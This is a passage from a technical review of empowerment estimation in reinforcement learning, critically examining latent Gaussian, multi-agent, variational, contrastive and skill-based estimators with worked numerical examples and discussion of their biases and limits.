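| Distance to the wall | Slope for tiny actions | Fitted slope | Empowerment from the fitted slope (nats) |
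|---|---|---|---|
| Far away | 1 | 1 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 2.14 |
| Almost 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.63 |

A greedy agent with the fitted score would move away from the wall, as it should.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, fit the channel this way with neural networks. One network compresses the state and another the action sequence. A third takes the compressed state and outputs a matrix that should turn the compressed actions into the compressed future state. Training minimises the prediction error plus the error in reconstructing the original states and actions. The program then computes the matrix's singular values and applies water-filling. The agent uses reinforcement learning to maximise its total empowerment over time, rather than moving greedily.

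Zhao and colleagues call the estimator unbiased, but this holds only if the compressed system is linear with Gaussian noise. The noise level in the compressed space is also arbitrary. The networks could represent the same states on a scale ten times larger, which would have the same effect as a hundred times more power and could change which state ranks highest. The formula uses this fixed noise level instead of measuring the randomness around the prediction. Suppose the same action moves the agent equally far on a dry floor and on a slippery one, with noise variances of 0.01 and 1. With unit power, the true empowerment is 2.31 nats on the dry floor and 0.35 nats on the slippery one, but the fitted matrix and the score are the same for both.

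Zhao and colleagues tested the latent Gaussian method on a ball in a box and on a pendulum. They compared it with two variational methods, which train a network to guess the actions from the outcome, one by Mohamed and Rezende and one from 2019 by Karl's group. All three methods brought the ball to the centre, but only the latent Gaussian method consistently stabilised the pendulum. Zhao and colleagues also compared the empowerment maps from these three methods and two that learn skills. All five produced the expected map for the ball. For the pendulum, only the latent Gaussian method and that of Karl's group came close to what Zhao and colleagues call the ground truth. Since the method from Karl's group produced a reasonable map, its failure to stabilise the pendulum consistently may have come from training the behaviour policy rather than from the shape of the map.

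The ground truth was a three-step linear-Gaussian calculation. It shares its main assumptions with the method that matched it best, and it may not be close to exact empowerment. The formula depends on the state only through the cosine of the angle that the pendulum would reach after two steps without any action. With time steps of 0.05 seconds, a one-metre pendulum and a power equal to the noise variance, it gives 0.700 nats at rest upright and 0.688 at rest hanging. The published maps are normalised, which hides the size of such differences. Once the power exceeds about a thousand times the noise variance, the formula ranks the hanging position higher.

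Zhao and colleagues treat stabilisation at an unstable equilibrium as an essential property of empowerment, and take it as a sign that an estimate is good. But Salge and colleagues had already found settings in which their pendulum stayed at the bottom. If exact empowerment also keeps the pendulum at the bottom in those settings, an estimator that always balances it upright would be wrong.

Across ten training runs, the method's average score varied less than those of the other methods and settled sooner, although this consistency doesn't show that the estimates were accurate. The method learned to swing up a pendulum from pairs of 64-by-64-pixel images, where Mohamed and Rezende's method failed to give the upright position a high score. On a cart with a pole, the agent learned the swing-up about as fast with the empowerment reward as with a reward for keeping the pole near the top. A simulated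 one-legged hopper, with a horizon of 64 steps, learned to stay standing through a 200-step test, while a random policy fell over. In a maze with two tunnels, adding enough empowerment to a reward for reaching a goal made the agent take the wider but longer tunnel.

### Two pendulums and a flock

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the linear method to agents that affect one another. It builds on the single-agent method of Tiomkin and colleagues, treating each agent's actions as a signal to that agent's own future state and the other agents' actions as additional noise. The program applies water-filling to one agent's channel at a time, holding the other agents' probing distributions fixed, and cycles through the agents until none of the distributions changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent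 can raise its own empowerment by changing only its own probing distribution.

For example, an agent whose actions produce a variance of 10 against a sensor noise of 1 has an empowerment of $\tfrac12\ln11=1.20$ nats. If a neighbour's imagined actions add a variance of 4, the agent's empowerment falls to $\tfrac12\ln3=0.55$ nats. The loss doesn't depend on what the neighbour will actually do. When an agent chooses its real action, the program instead assumes that all the others do nothing.

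In the first experiment, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums. Each agent controlled the torque on one pendulum and sensed only that pendulum's angle. Shah and colleagues varied the maximum torque of both agents and used a horizon of 1.3 seconds. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing up and hold the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the top, but no agent did so with a torque below about 0.5.

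The joint swing-up, which Shah and colleagues describe as cooperation, doesn't show that either agent helped the other, because two unconnected pendulums with strong enough motors would also both swing up. A second version, in which the right agent maximised the left agent's empowerment, gives better evidence of help. The left pendulum then reached the top over a much wider range of torques, including some at which it couldn't rise when both agents were selfish. A pendulum counted as upright if it was within 1 radian (57 degrees) of vertical, which is a generous definition.

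The second experiment used 125 agents in a Vicsek flock, a standard model in which agents move at constant speed and turn towards the average direction of their neighbours. Shah and colleagues also let each agent control its angular acceleration, while sensing only its own heading. Without this control, the flock aligned completely and average empowerment fell. When every agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock formed a band with two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

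In a variant with 100 agents, one agent was the leader and all the others maximised its empowerment. The others aligned with one another, and the leader travelled in the opposite direction.

A simplified calculation suggests why opposition is empowering. Suppose each neighbour pulls on an agent's heading in proportion to the sine of the angle between them. Among aligned neighbours, the pull undoes any small turn. If half the neighbours face the other way, the pulls cancel. If all of them do, the pull enlarges the turn, just as gravity enlarges a small push on an upright pendulum. Over a horizon in which alignment would shrink a turn to 37% of its size, opposition would enlarge it to 272%. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 for the original turn, the three cases give:

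| Neighbours | Empowerment (nats) |
|---|---|
| All aligned with the agent | 0.43 |
| Half aligned, half opposed | 1.20 |
| All opposed | 2.16 |

The leader's behaviour fits this well. The two streams fit it less well, because Shah and colleagues think the agents inside the band are probably almost completely aligned with their nearest neighbours, and such agents should have little control.

The linear approximation may also affect which patterns appear. It covers only small turns within the current arrangement, so an agent's score leaves out the option of turning around to join the other stream. Likewise, if the tendon between the pendulums is slack when neither motor acts, the score includes no interaction between them, even though a hard push would pull the tendon tight.

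Shah and colleagues report systematically varying only the torque. They leave the effects of horizon and sensor to future work, although they expect other sensors to produce other patterns. They cite an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner as evidence that sensing matters. In that model, agents maximise the number of different views they could have of one another, and they form cohesive, aligned flocks. But the model also has a different objective, discrete actions and different rules of motion. Running the 125-agent flock with a sensor for position as well as heading would isolate the effect of the sensor.

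## Variational lower bounds on empowerment

The Gaussian methods need a formula for how outcomes spread, which can fail near walls or where the future branches. A variational lower bound needs only a record of the agent's actions and their outcomes, plus a decoder, a network that learns to predict the actions from the outcome. If the decoder can do this, the actions must have affected the outcome.

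### Barber and Agakov's bound

Barber and Agakov published the bound in 2003. It starts from mutual information written as a drop in uncertainty about the actions:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S',s)$$

Here $A$ is the action sequence and $S'$ is the state the agent senses at the end. The first term is the entropy of the probing distribution, which the agent knows because it draws the sequences itself. The second depends on the posterior $p(a\mid s',s)$, the probability that the agent took sequence $a$, given that it started in $s$ and ended in $s'$. Computing the posterior exactly requires the outcome probabilities of every sequence, the same table that makes Blahut–Arimoto so computationally demanding.

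Barber and Agakov put a decoder $q(a\mid s',s)$ in place of the posterior. Since $\ln p=\ln q+\ln(p/q)$, the mutual information splits into two parts:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=\underbrace{H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(a\mid s',s)\big]}_{\text{the bound}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[D\big(p(a\mid s',s)\,\|\,q(a\mid s',s)\big)\big]}_{\text{the decoder gap}}$$

The bound is the entropy of the probing distribution plus the average log probability that the decoder gives to the actions taken. The mutual information minus the bound is the decoder gap, which is the decoder's average divergence from the true posterior. A divergence can't be negative, so the bound can't exceed the mutual information, and the two are equal only when the decoder matches the posterior.

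A probing gap remains even with a perfect decoder, because the probing distribution in use may not be the best one. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* writes the two gaps as one chain:

$$H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}[\ln q]\;\le\;I_\omega(A;S'\mid s)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}(s)$$

where $\omega$ is the probing distribution.

Both gaps appear at the end of the corridor. The agent starts in cell 1 and takes one step. "Left" and "stay" leave it in cell 1, and "right" takes it to cell 2, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

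| Probing distribution | Decoder | Bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Gives every action 1/3, whatever the outcome | 0 |
| Uniform | Half trained: 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for left, stay and right in cell 1; 0.5 for right in cell 2 | 0.37 |
| Uniform | Exact posterior | 0.92 |
| Half on "right", a quarter on each of the others | Exact posterior | 1.00 |

When the agent is in cell 1, the exact posterior assigns probability 1/2 each to "left" and "stay". Guesses drawn from it are often wrong, but this doesn't reduce empowerment, because two actions with the same outcome count as one.

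The bound is practical because the outcome probabilities enter only through an average, which a program can estimate by acting and watching what happens, without a model of the world. The decoder is trained by ordinary supervised learning on recorded examples. One could also train a network to predict outcomes from actions, but *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that this is usually harder, since a transition typically has few possible causes while a state can have many possible successors.

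### Mohamed and Rezende's training loop

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) applied the bound to agents that see only images. The program repeats five steps.

1. Let the agent act, and store its starting states, its next $K$ actions and the states where it ended up.
2. Adjust the decoder to give the stored actions a higher probability. The decoder guesses the actions one at a time, using the starting state, the end state and the previous action.
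3. Move the probing distribution towards the best one for the current decoder:

$$\omega^*(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta u(s,a)}}{Z(s)},\qquad u(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\ln q(a\mid s',s)\big]$$

4. Train a further network to output the resulting score of the state, $\frac1\beta\ln Z(s)$.
5. Choose the action whose next state has the highest expected score.

With $\beta=1$ and an exact decoder, step 3 is a round of Blahut–Arimoto. The average log posterior of a sequence is then $\ln\omega(a)+d(a)$, where $d(a)$ is the divergence of its outcome distribution from the average one, so the new weight is the old one multiplied by $e^{d(a)}$. The constant $\beta$ arises because Mohamed and Rezende limited the entropy of the probing distribution, whose spread can otherwise grow without bound when actions are continuous. If $\beta$ is above 1, entropy counts for less, and the score of a state with discrete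 actions falls further below its empowerment.

The decoder's computation grows only in proportion to the horizon. Mohamed and Rezende nevertheless used a horizon of five steps in every experiment.

The first test compared the method with exact Blahut–Arimoto values in rooms with at most 400 states. The networks took 20-by-20-pixel images as input. The estimated and exact empowerment maps both peaked at the centre of a large room, at the centre of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors of a two-room world. For the two rooms, the correlation between estimated and exact values was 1.00, but $R^2$ was 0.90. If $R^2$ measures how closely the estimates equal the exact values, the estimates were shifted or rescaled but kept almost the right order, and a greedy agent needs only the order.

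In the other experiments, parts of the environment moved or could be moved. Empowerment was low around a fixed box and high around a box the agent could push. In a world with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, then near the door. In a maze filling with lava, an agent walled itself into a corridor. In a continuous physics simulation, an agent rolled away from a predator that was chasing it.

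These results resemble what we would expect from exact empowerment, but Mohamed and Rezende compare their estimates with exact values only in the static rooms. The key adds a variable that the decoder must recognise, and each movable box adds many more possible scenes. A good match in the static rooms therefore doesn't show that the estimates are accurate in these harder worlds, where the method is most useful. Mohamed and Rezende also write that working from images removes the need to choose a state representation, but using images is itself a choice of sensed variables.

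### Closed-loop options

The action sequences in this method are open-loop. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, replaced them with options, which are policies that react to the current state and decide when to stop. The agent draws an option $\Omega$ at random, follows it to a final state $s_f$, and receives the reward

$$r=\ln q(\Omega\mid s_0,s_f)-\ln p(\Omega\mid s_0)$$

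where $s_0$ is the starting state. The decoder now guesses the option instead of the actions. The average reward is Barber and Agakov's bound with options as the input, so an option earns more if it ends somewhere the others don't. Reinforcement learning then improves the options themselves, as well as the decoder.

In a noisy grid world with 30 options, each option learned to navigate to its own small region. However large the grid is, 30 options can carry at most $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits.

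A second grid world had a safe corridor and an open square full of traps. In some cells of the square only left and right were safe, and in the others only up and down. Moves sometimes failed, so an agent that followed a fixed list of actions soon lost track of which kind of cell it was in. Gregor and colleagues computed exact open-loop empowerment for action sequences of one to six steps and found that it fell in the square as the sequences grew longer. An agent with options learned to cross the square safely. As on the windy bridge, an agent that greedily maximised open-loop empowerment would go to the more cramped area, in this case the corridor.

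They also compared learned open-loop and closed-loop agents in ordinary noisy grids. In a 25-by-25 world of four rooms, the estimated number of reliably reachable states was 4.7 for open-loop agents and 45.9 for closed-loop ones. Both numbers are lower bounds from trained networks, so part of the difference could come from how well each agent learned. The trap world provides clearer evidence because its open-loop values are exact.

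Gregor and colleagues found the options difficult to train. Their method worked with simple linear learners, but with neural networks it failed until they trained the policy with the reward fixed, and then the reward with the policy fixed. With a continuous range of options, only some runs succeeded.

The second algorithm in *Variational Intrinsic Control* drops the explicit list of options. One network picks each action from what the agent has seen so far, and a second, the decoder, predicts the same action given the final observation as well. The reward adds up how much the final observation raises the log-probability of each action taken. The decoder has a stable target from the start because it predicts real actions instead of labels whose meaning changes during training.

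The second algorithm produced larger estimates of 6.0 nats (about 400 states) in the four rooms without noise and 7.1 nats (about 1,200 states) in a small world with three pushable blocks. In one experiment, the agent saw images of two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit by one, wrapping round after nine. The program drew a new handwritten example after each change. Any digit is at most five changes from any other, so ten actions are just enough to reach all 100 pairs. The estimate of 4.6 nats, or 99.5 states, nearly matches this count. The decoder had learned to ignore the handwriting, which the agent couldn't control.

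This check doesn't extend to stochastic environments. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) reports that the second algorithm's reward is biased there and that training then converges to suboptimal solutions.

### A differentiable model

Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, went back to single actions but gave the program a differentiable model of the world. The program can then calculate how a small change in an imagined action would change the outcome, and use this to improve the decoder and the probing distribution together. Without such a model, they argue, the step meant to improve the probing distribution only raises its entropy, which is why Mohamed and Rezende had to limit that entropy.

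A separate behaviour policy learns to maximise the sum of one-step empowerment over a longer period. After training, the agent uses only this policy and no longer estimates empowerment, so it can act in real time. Where the equations of motion were unknown, Karl and colleagues learned a model from recorded data.

They reported sensible behaviour in four systems. A pendulum swung up and balanced. A ball in a box moved away from the walls, which absorbed any push against them, but once near the centre it did not move towards any particular position. Four balls, each with 40 distance sensors, also avoided the walls and moved closer together without colliding. Being close raised their empowerment because the sensor readings then changed more with each movement, so this behaviour depends on the choice of sensor. A two-legged robot learned to keep its balance.

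The pendulum result is harder to attribute to the objective than it looks. In the equations Karl and colleagues list, a torque $u$ adds $0.15\,u$ to the next angular velocity and $0.0075\,u$ to the next angle, whatever the current angle. If the noise is the same everywhere, exact one-step empowerment is therefore the same for a pendulum at rest upright and one at rest hanging. It falls only near the simulator's speed limit. The listed equations contain no noise, and without noise exact empowerment is infinite in both positions. In either case, summing these equal values over time gives the agent no reason to swing up.

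The preference in the one-step version must then come from the estimate, unless the program included noise that varied with the state. The decoder outputs a mean and a spread for the action, and its precision can differ between states. It also trains only in states that the behaviour policy visits, so a pendulum that spends more time upright gives its decoder more training data there. This could strengthen an existing preference, but it doesn't explain why the preference is for upright. Karl and colleagues also computed a five-step map, which peaked at the upright position. Over five steps, the exact value can depend on the angle because the pendulum's motion near the top amplifies an early push.

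### Familiar and easily decoded states

A lower bound can rank states wrongly if the gap differs between them. Suppose state A lets the agent reach four outcomes, each with its own action, and the decoder always identifies the action correctly. With uniform probing the score is $\log_2 4+\log_2 1=2$ bits, which is exact. State B offers eight outcomes, but the decoder gives the right action a probability of only 0.25. The score is

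$$\log_2 8+\log_2 0.25=3-2=1\text{ bit}$$

The true empowerment of B is 3 bits, which is higher than A's. A greedy agent still stays at A, even though the decoder at B is already twice as good as a random guess. B would score higher than A only if its decoder gave the right answer a probability above 0.5.

Training the decoder on examples from B would fix this. Suppose the decoder estimates probabilities by counting, and starts with one imaginary observation of each of the eight actions for every outcome. After $k$ real tries of each action, it gives the correct action probability $(k+1)/(k+8)$, which is 0.22 after one try of each. B overtakes A after seven tries of each, or 56 in total. But an agent that stays at A collects no examples at B, so the decoder never improves there.

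Gregor and colleagues describe this problem in their first algorithm. An agent that reaches a new state should investigate it, because it may offer new options. But the decoder hasn't been trained on that state, so its prediction is probably wrong, and the agent receives a low reward for going there. They found that the algorithm represented familiar regions well but failed to expand into new ones. Their second algorithm reduces the problem by also training the decoder on random exploratory moves.

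Mohamed and Rezende's agent gets its empowerment scores from a network. In states with no data, the network extrapolates, so its estimate may be higher or lower than the true empowerment. If the estimate is too high, the agent goes to the state, collects examples and corrects the error. The agent stays away from states whose estimates are too low, so those errors persist.

Exploration depends on the estimator as well as on empowerment itself. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) trained two networks to predict the agent's next observation, one given the agent's action and one without it. The agent's reward was the difference between the networks' errors plus a reward for reaching a distant goal. They compared this agent with a curious one, rewarded for unfamiliar observations, and with one rewarded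 only for reaching the goal.

| Average frames before first success (millions) | Goal only | Curious | Empowerment-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rooms in a row | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Key and locked door | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Corridor with a key | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The empowerment-inspired agent was much faster than the goal-only agent in the first world and slightly faster in the third. In the second, no difference was significant until Massari and colleagues removed an unusual run, and then the curious agent came out ahead. They chose the direction of their one-sided tests after looking at the plots, which makes the smaller differences less convincing. Their reward isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound on anything, because it subtracts one imperfect prediction error from another. So the results are evidence against a general claim that empowerment-like rewards prevent exploration,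 but they don't solve the problem with a decoder that predicts actions.

Besides familiarity, the range of distributions the decoder can represent affects how easy a state is to decode. Suppose an agent can steer left or right around a pillar and arrive at the same place. The steering values that lead there form two narrow peaks, say at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A decoder that outputs a single Gaussian has to cover both peaks and everything between them. Even after unlimited training, its estimate for that outcome is 1.6 nats too low. The decoder therefore penalises a state for offering two routes to the same place, which exact empowerment doesn't do. Random sampling, by contrast, favours such places. A decoder that can represent several peaks avoids the problem, as Mohamed and Rezende's does for discrete actions.

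### Limits on measuring large values

Better decoders can't remove every limit. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that takes $N$ samples of two variables and returns a number. They required the number to stay at or below the true mutual information with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. They proved that for $N\ge50$, such a method must with at least 96% probability return a value no greater than

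$$2\ln N+5\text{ nats}$$

With 1,000 samples the limit is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits. With a million it is only 47 bits.

The reason resembles the birthday problem. If 1,000 samples contain no repeats, they could come from a few million equally likely values or from infinitely many, since a repeat would be unlikely in either case. A cautious method has to allow for the smaller number. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a related limit, that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the mutual information. Ten nats would require about 22,000 samples, and twenty nats about 485 million.

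*Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) cites this limit as a reason to look for other ways of estimating empowerment. But the theorem covers methods that assume no knowledge of either variable, and an agent knows the distribution of its own imagined actions. If it sets 60 switches uniformly at random and sees all of them afterwards, the entropy of the settings is known to be 60 bits, and only the decoder's average log probability has to be estimated. McAllester and Stratos show that, for a fixed decoder with a cap on its worst log probability, the error of such an average over $N$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

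With 10,000 fresh samples and a decoder that gives the correct setting a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly, their formula yields a lower bound of about 58.9 bits at 99% confidence. The theorem's limit is 33.8 bits for someone who sees only recorded pairs of actions and outcomes and doesn't know how the agent chose the actions. So Barber and Agakov's bound can certify large values of empowerment when the decoder is good.

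Contrastive estimators have a stricter limit. They replace the decoder with a network that picks the true action sequence out of a line-up. For each outcome, the program takes the sequence that produced it, adds $N-1$ others drawn from the probing distribution, and computes

$$\hat I=\ln N+\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{f(a_{\text{true}},s')}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(a_i,s')}\right]$$

where $f$ is the network's positive score for how well a sequence fits the outcome. The fraction is the probability of picking the true sequence. Its logarithm can't be positive, so the estimate can't exceed $\ln N$. With 128 candidates the ceiling is 4.85 nats, or exactly 7 bits.

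McAllester and Stratos tested this on pairs of Gaussian variables whose mutual information they could calculate. They trained each estimator on batches of 128 samples.

| True value (nats) | Contrastive estimate | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The last column shows their own proposal, which fits a separate model for each entropy and subtracts one estimate from the other. It came close to all three values, but it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. The figures are for a model of the right shape, though a model of the wrong shape did about as well.

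A ceiling does more than make the numbers too low. It removes the differences that a greedy agent needs. Take states where every sequence leads to its own outcome, and give the contrastive method a perfect network. It can still fail to pick the true sequence if the same one appears in the line-up more than once. With 128 candidates, the expected estimates are:

| Outcomes | Empowerment (bits) | Contrastive estimate (bits) |
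|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 64 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 256 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 6.9 |
| About a million | 20 | 7.0 |

The last two states differ by 10 bits in empowerment but only about 0.1 bits in estimated empowerment, so a small training error could reverse their ranking. An agent using this estimator would avoid very restrictive states but have almost no reason to prefer any of the others. Gregor and colleagues reported 6.0 nats for the four noiseless rooms and 7.1 nats for the pushable blocks. Both values exceed the 4.85-nat ceiling for 128 candidates, so with that many candidates the two worlds would get nearly the same estimate. Raising the ceiling by one bit requires doubling the number of candidates.

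When a decoder selects from a fixed set of options, the empowerment estimate has a similar upper limit, the logarithm of the number of options. The same limit applies to the skill-based estimators of 2026 when their set of skills is finite.

### Overfitting

The lower bound holds on average over fresh samples, but an estimate that reuses the decoder's training samples can exceed the true empowerment. Suppose an agent's controls are disconnected and it observes a screen of random static. It tries each of its 81 four-step sequences once, and every resulting image is different. A large enough network can memorise which sequence preceded each image and give every correct answer a probability close to 1. On those 81 samples, the estimate is close to $\log_2 81=6.34$ bits, although the true value is zero. On 81 new samples, the same decoder would assign high probability to wrong sequences, and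 the estimate would fall far below zero.

The decoder would have nothing to memorise on a blank screen, so the estimate there would be zero. An agent with an overfitted decoder would therefore go to the static, much as an agent using the plug-in estimate goes towards chance outcomes.

So the same estimator can err in both directions. It overestimates a state's empowerment when the decoder has been trained many times on a small set of noisy examples, but usually underestimates it when the decoder has had little training on that state. Knowing that the formula is a lower bound isn't enough for a researcher to tell which error dominates.

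Testing the decoder on samples it hasn't trained on restores the guarantee on average, although a small test set can still produce an overestimate by chance. McAllester and Stratos also give a correction that needs no separate test set, which adds a penalty to the decoder's training error. The penalty grows with the size of the network's weights and shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, so a network with many large weights needs more data for an equally reliable estimate.

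The order of training and reward computation can also introduce error. As listed, Gregor and colleagues' second algorithm trains the decoder on a trajectory and then uses the updated decoder to compute that trajectory's reward. One small update probably adds little error, but replaying a limited store of experience many times would add more. Computing each reward before the decoder trains on that trajectory would remove this source of error.

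## Estimating empowerment from learned skills

The options in *Variational Intrinsic Control* gave a lower bound on the empowerment of the state where they started. Most later work instead used the same kind of reward to teach an agent a varied set of skills. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, the skill-learning method DIAYN trains its decoder to recognise a skill from all the states the agent visits, not just the last one. These methods usually produce skills that all start from the same place.

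In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues use learned skills to compare the empowerment of different states. The agent runs the skills from a state, and a classifier predicts from the outcome which skill the agent ran. The better the classifier's predictions, the higher the estimate of that state's empowerment. A second policy learns to reach the states with the highest estimates.

### Skills as probes of a state

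In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues define the empowerment of a starting state $s_0$ as

$$\mathcal{E}(s_0)=\max_{\pi}\,I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)$$

The agent draws a skill $Z$ at random in $s_0$ and keeps it throughout. The policy $\pi$ chooses actions based on the skill and the current state, and $S_+$ is the state at a random later time. The process stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so $S_+$ is on average about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. If a learned set of skills leads to clearly different outcomes, its effective empowerment is high, so the state's potential empowerment must be high too. If the outcomes are hard to tell apart, the agent may not have learned the right skills yet.

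Ji and colleagues prove that in the best possible set of skills, every skill's outcome distribution diverges equally from the average one, and no other policy the agent could follow from $s_0$ has an outcome distribution that diverges further. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm converges at this same condition, but here it applies to whole policies instead of action sequences. For small grids, they generate 500 or 1,000 random reward functions, find the best policy for each, and run Blahut–Arimoto on those policies. The result is a lower bound on empowerment because the random rewards may miss some useful policies.

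This definition can cover a much longer horizon than a list of action sequences can. One five-by-five grid had a key at the top of a hallway and some cells that the agent could enter only with the key. With $\gamma=0.99$, the agent fetched the key and then went to the middle of the grid. In an eight-by-eight grid divided by a wall, the best place depended on the horizon. When the wall had an opening at its end, the middle of each half scored highest with $\gamma=0.5$, while the opening scored highest with $\gamma=0.95$.

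In larger worlds, a program has to learn its skills, and with $K$ skills the estimate can't exceed $\log K$. In the corridor, an agent with three skills can reach three different cells in two steps from any starting cell, so the estimate is $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits everywhere. Exact two-step empowerment is higher in the centre, but the agent would need five skills for the estimate to show the full difference.

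*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) notes that earlier methods also fix how often the agent uses each skill and train only the policy. Ji and colleagues prove that fixing these frequencies doesn't lower the score if the skills form a continuum, but can lower it if there are finitely many skills. For example, suppose an agent has two skills, and its most forceful action opens a door half the time. The best pair of skills is "don't try" and "try as hard as possible". Using them equally often gives 0.311 bits, while trying 40% of the time gives 0.322.

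### Many bits in a tiny space

Ji and colleagues also show that an agent may need to do very little to get a high score. Suppose it can jump to any of $K$ resting places and stay there, and each skill picks a different place. The process stops before the jump with probability $1-\gamma$, and otherwise the outcome reveals the skill. The information is therefore $\gamma\log K$, however close together the places are.

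In a continuous world, all $K$ places can lie inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the average rewards of any two skills then differ by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. For example, with 1,024 places within a millimetre of one point and $\gamma=0.99$, the agent has 9.9 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the agent's choice of skill changes the average reward by less than 0.002. With a continuum of places in the ball, empowerment is infinite, but the average rewards still differ by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$.

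This is the infinite capacity of a noiseless channel again, but it also gives a learning agent a shortcut. A robot could hold a slightly different joint angle for each skill. If the classifier can distinguish the angles, the robot scores as well as one that walks to a different part of the room for each skill, and holding an angle is much easier to learn.

In worlds with finitely many states, Ji and colleagues do find a link between empowerment and usefulness. They assume that the agent learns its reward only after it has learned its skills, and that the reward favours no state in advance. The information between skills and outcomes then sets a lower bound on the average gain from choosing the best skill for the reward. But the state with more empowerment need not offer the larger gain. In their example, one state has two skills that reliably lead to two different places, which gives 1 bit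 of empowerment. Another has three skills that each reach their own place 77% of the time and otherwise end up in one of the other two, which gives 0.57 bits. The agent's expected gain is larger in the second state.

### The two-policy method

The method in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains a potential policy to look for empowered states and a skill policy to test them.

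1. Run the potential policy for the first part of an episode. The state it reaches is the switch state $s_0$.
2. Draw a skill $z$ at random from the surface of a sphere, and run the skill policy with that skill until the episode ends.
3. Take pairs of states separated by a random number of steps, with longer gaps geometrically less likely. Train the classifier to pick the skill that connects each pair out of a line-up of random skills.
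4. Train the skill policy to reach states from which the classifier can recognise the skill.
5. Estimate the empowerment of a state by averaging the predicted rewards of eight random skills that start there.
6. Train the potential policy with this estimate as its reward, and repeat.

The random gap sets the horizon. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues used $\gamma=0.95$, so outcomes are 20 steps ahead on average and fewer than 1% are more than 100 steps ahead. A list of every 20-step action sequence in Crafter would have about $4\times10^{24}$ entries.

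The classifier scores a skill by how well it matches the agent's movement in a learned representation $\phi$:

$$f(s,s_+,z)=\frac{z\cdot\big(\phi(s_+)-\phi(s)\big)}{0.1}$$

An agent that returns to where it began scores zero for every skill. To make a skill recognisable, the agent has to move steadily through the representation in that skill's direction.

The skill policy's reward at each new state $s'$ is

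$$r=f(s_0,s',z)-\lambda\ln\Big(\frac{1}{1024}\sum_{j=1}^{1024}e^{f(s_0,s',z_j)}\Big)$$

where the skill actually used is one of the 1,024 in the sum. With $\lambda=1$, the average reward is the familiar variational lower bound. It can't exceed $\ln 1024=6.93$ nats, or 10 bits, so SEE has a ceiling even though its skills form a continuum. The guarantee also assumes exact averages. SEE predicts them with a neural network, so an individual estimate can be too high.

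With $\lambda=0$, the reward is no longer a bound on anything. It simply grows with the distance travelled in the representation. We can compare the two rewards for two-dimensional skills when the agent moves exactly in the skill's direction:

| Reward with $\lambda=0$ | Reward with $\lambda=1$ (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 3.22 |

Once a skill is easy to recognise, going further adds little to the normalised reward ($\lambda=1$), but the unnormalised reward ($\lambda=0$) keeps growing in proportion. Ji and colleagues wanted the exploration this encourages, so they kept $\lambda=0$ for the first 30% of training, then raised it steadily to 1 and held it there for the last 20%.

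The two-stage rollout addresses a decoder's tendency to underrate unfamiliar states. It gives the classifier examples from the states that the potential policy reaches, which are the ones the classifier has to score. When Ji and colleagues removed the switch and trained both policies from the usual starting state, the potential policy no longer behaved consistently in two of their three continuous tasks. The switch doesn't help with promising states that neither policy visits.

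### An ant, a ball and some blocks

Ji and colleagues tested SEE on a simulated four-legged ant in an arena with a ball, and on a robot gripper with three cubes. The potential policy ran for 100 steps and the skill policy for the next 300. The researchers chose which variables to give the classifier, but always gave both policies all of them.

| Scored variables | Potential policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|
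| All 42 variables of the ant and ball | Walks to the centre and stays | Spread out across the arena |
| Position of the ball | Goes to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| Positions of the three cubes | Moves behind the cubes and stays | Knock them in different directions |

The first two rows seem to show that the scored variables determine where the ant goes. The skills support this, because the ant kicks the ball in different directions when only the ball is scored. The potential policy is weaker evidence, because walking to the ball is the same, or nearly the same, as walking to the centre. In the first task, the ball lies only 1.5 metres from the centre of a 576-square-metre arena, and in the second it starts at the centre. Placing the ball near a wall would show which of the two the ant walks to.

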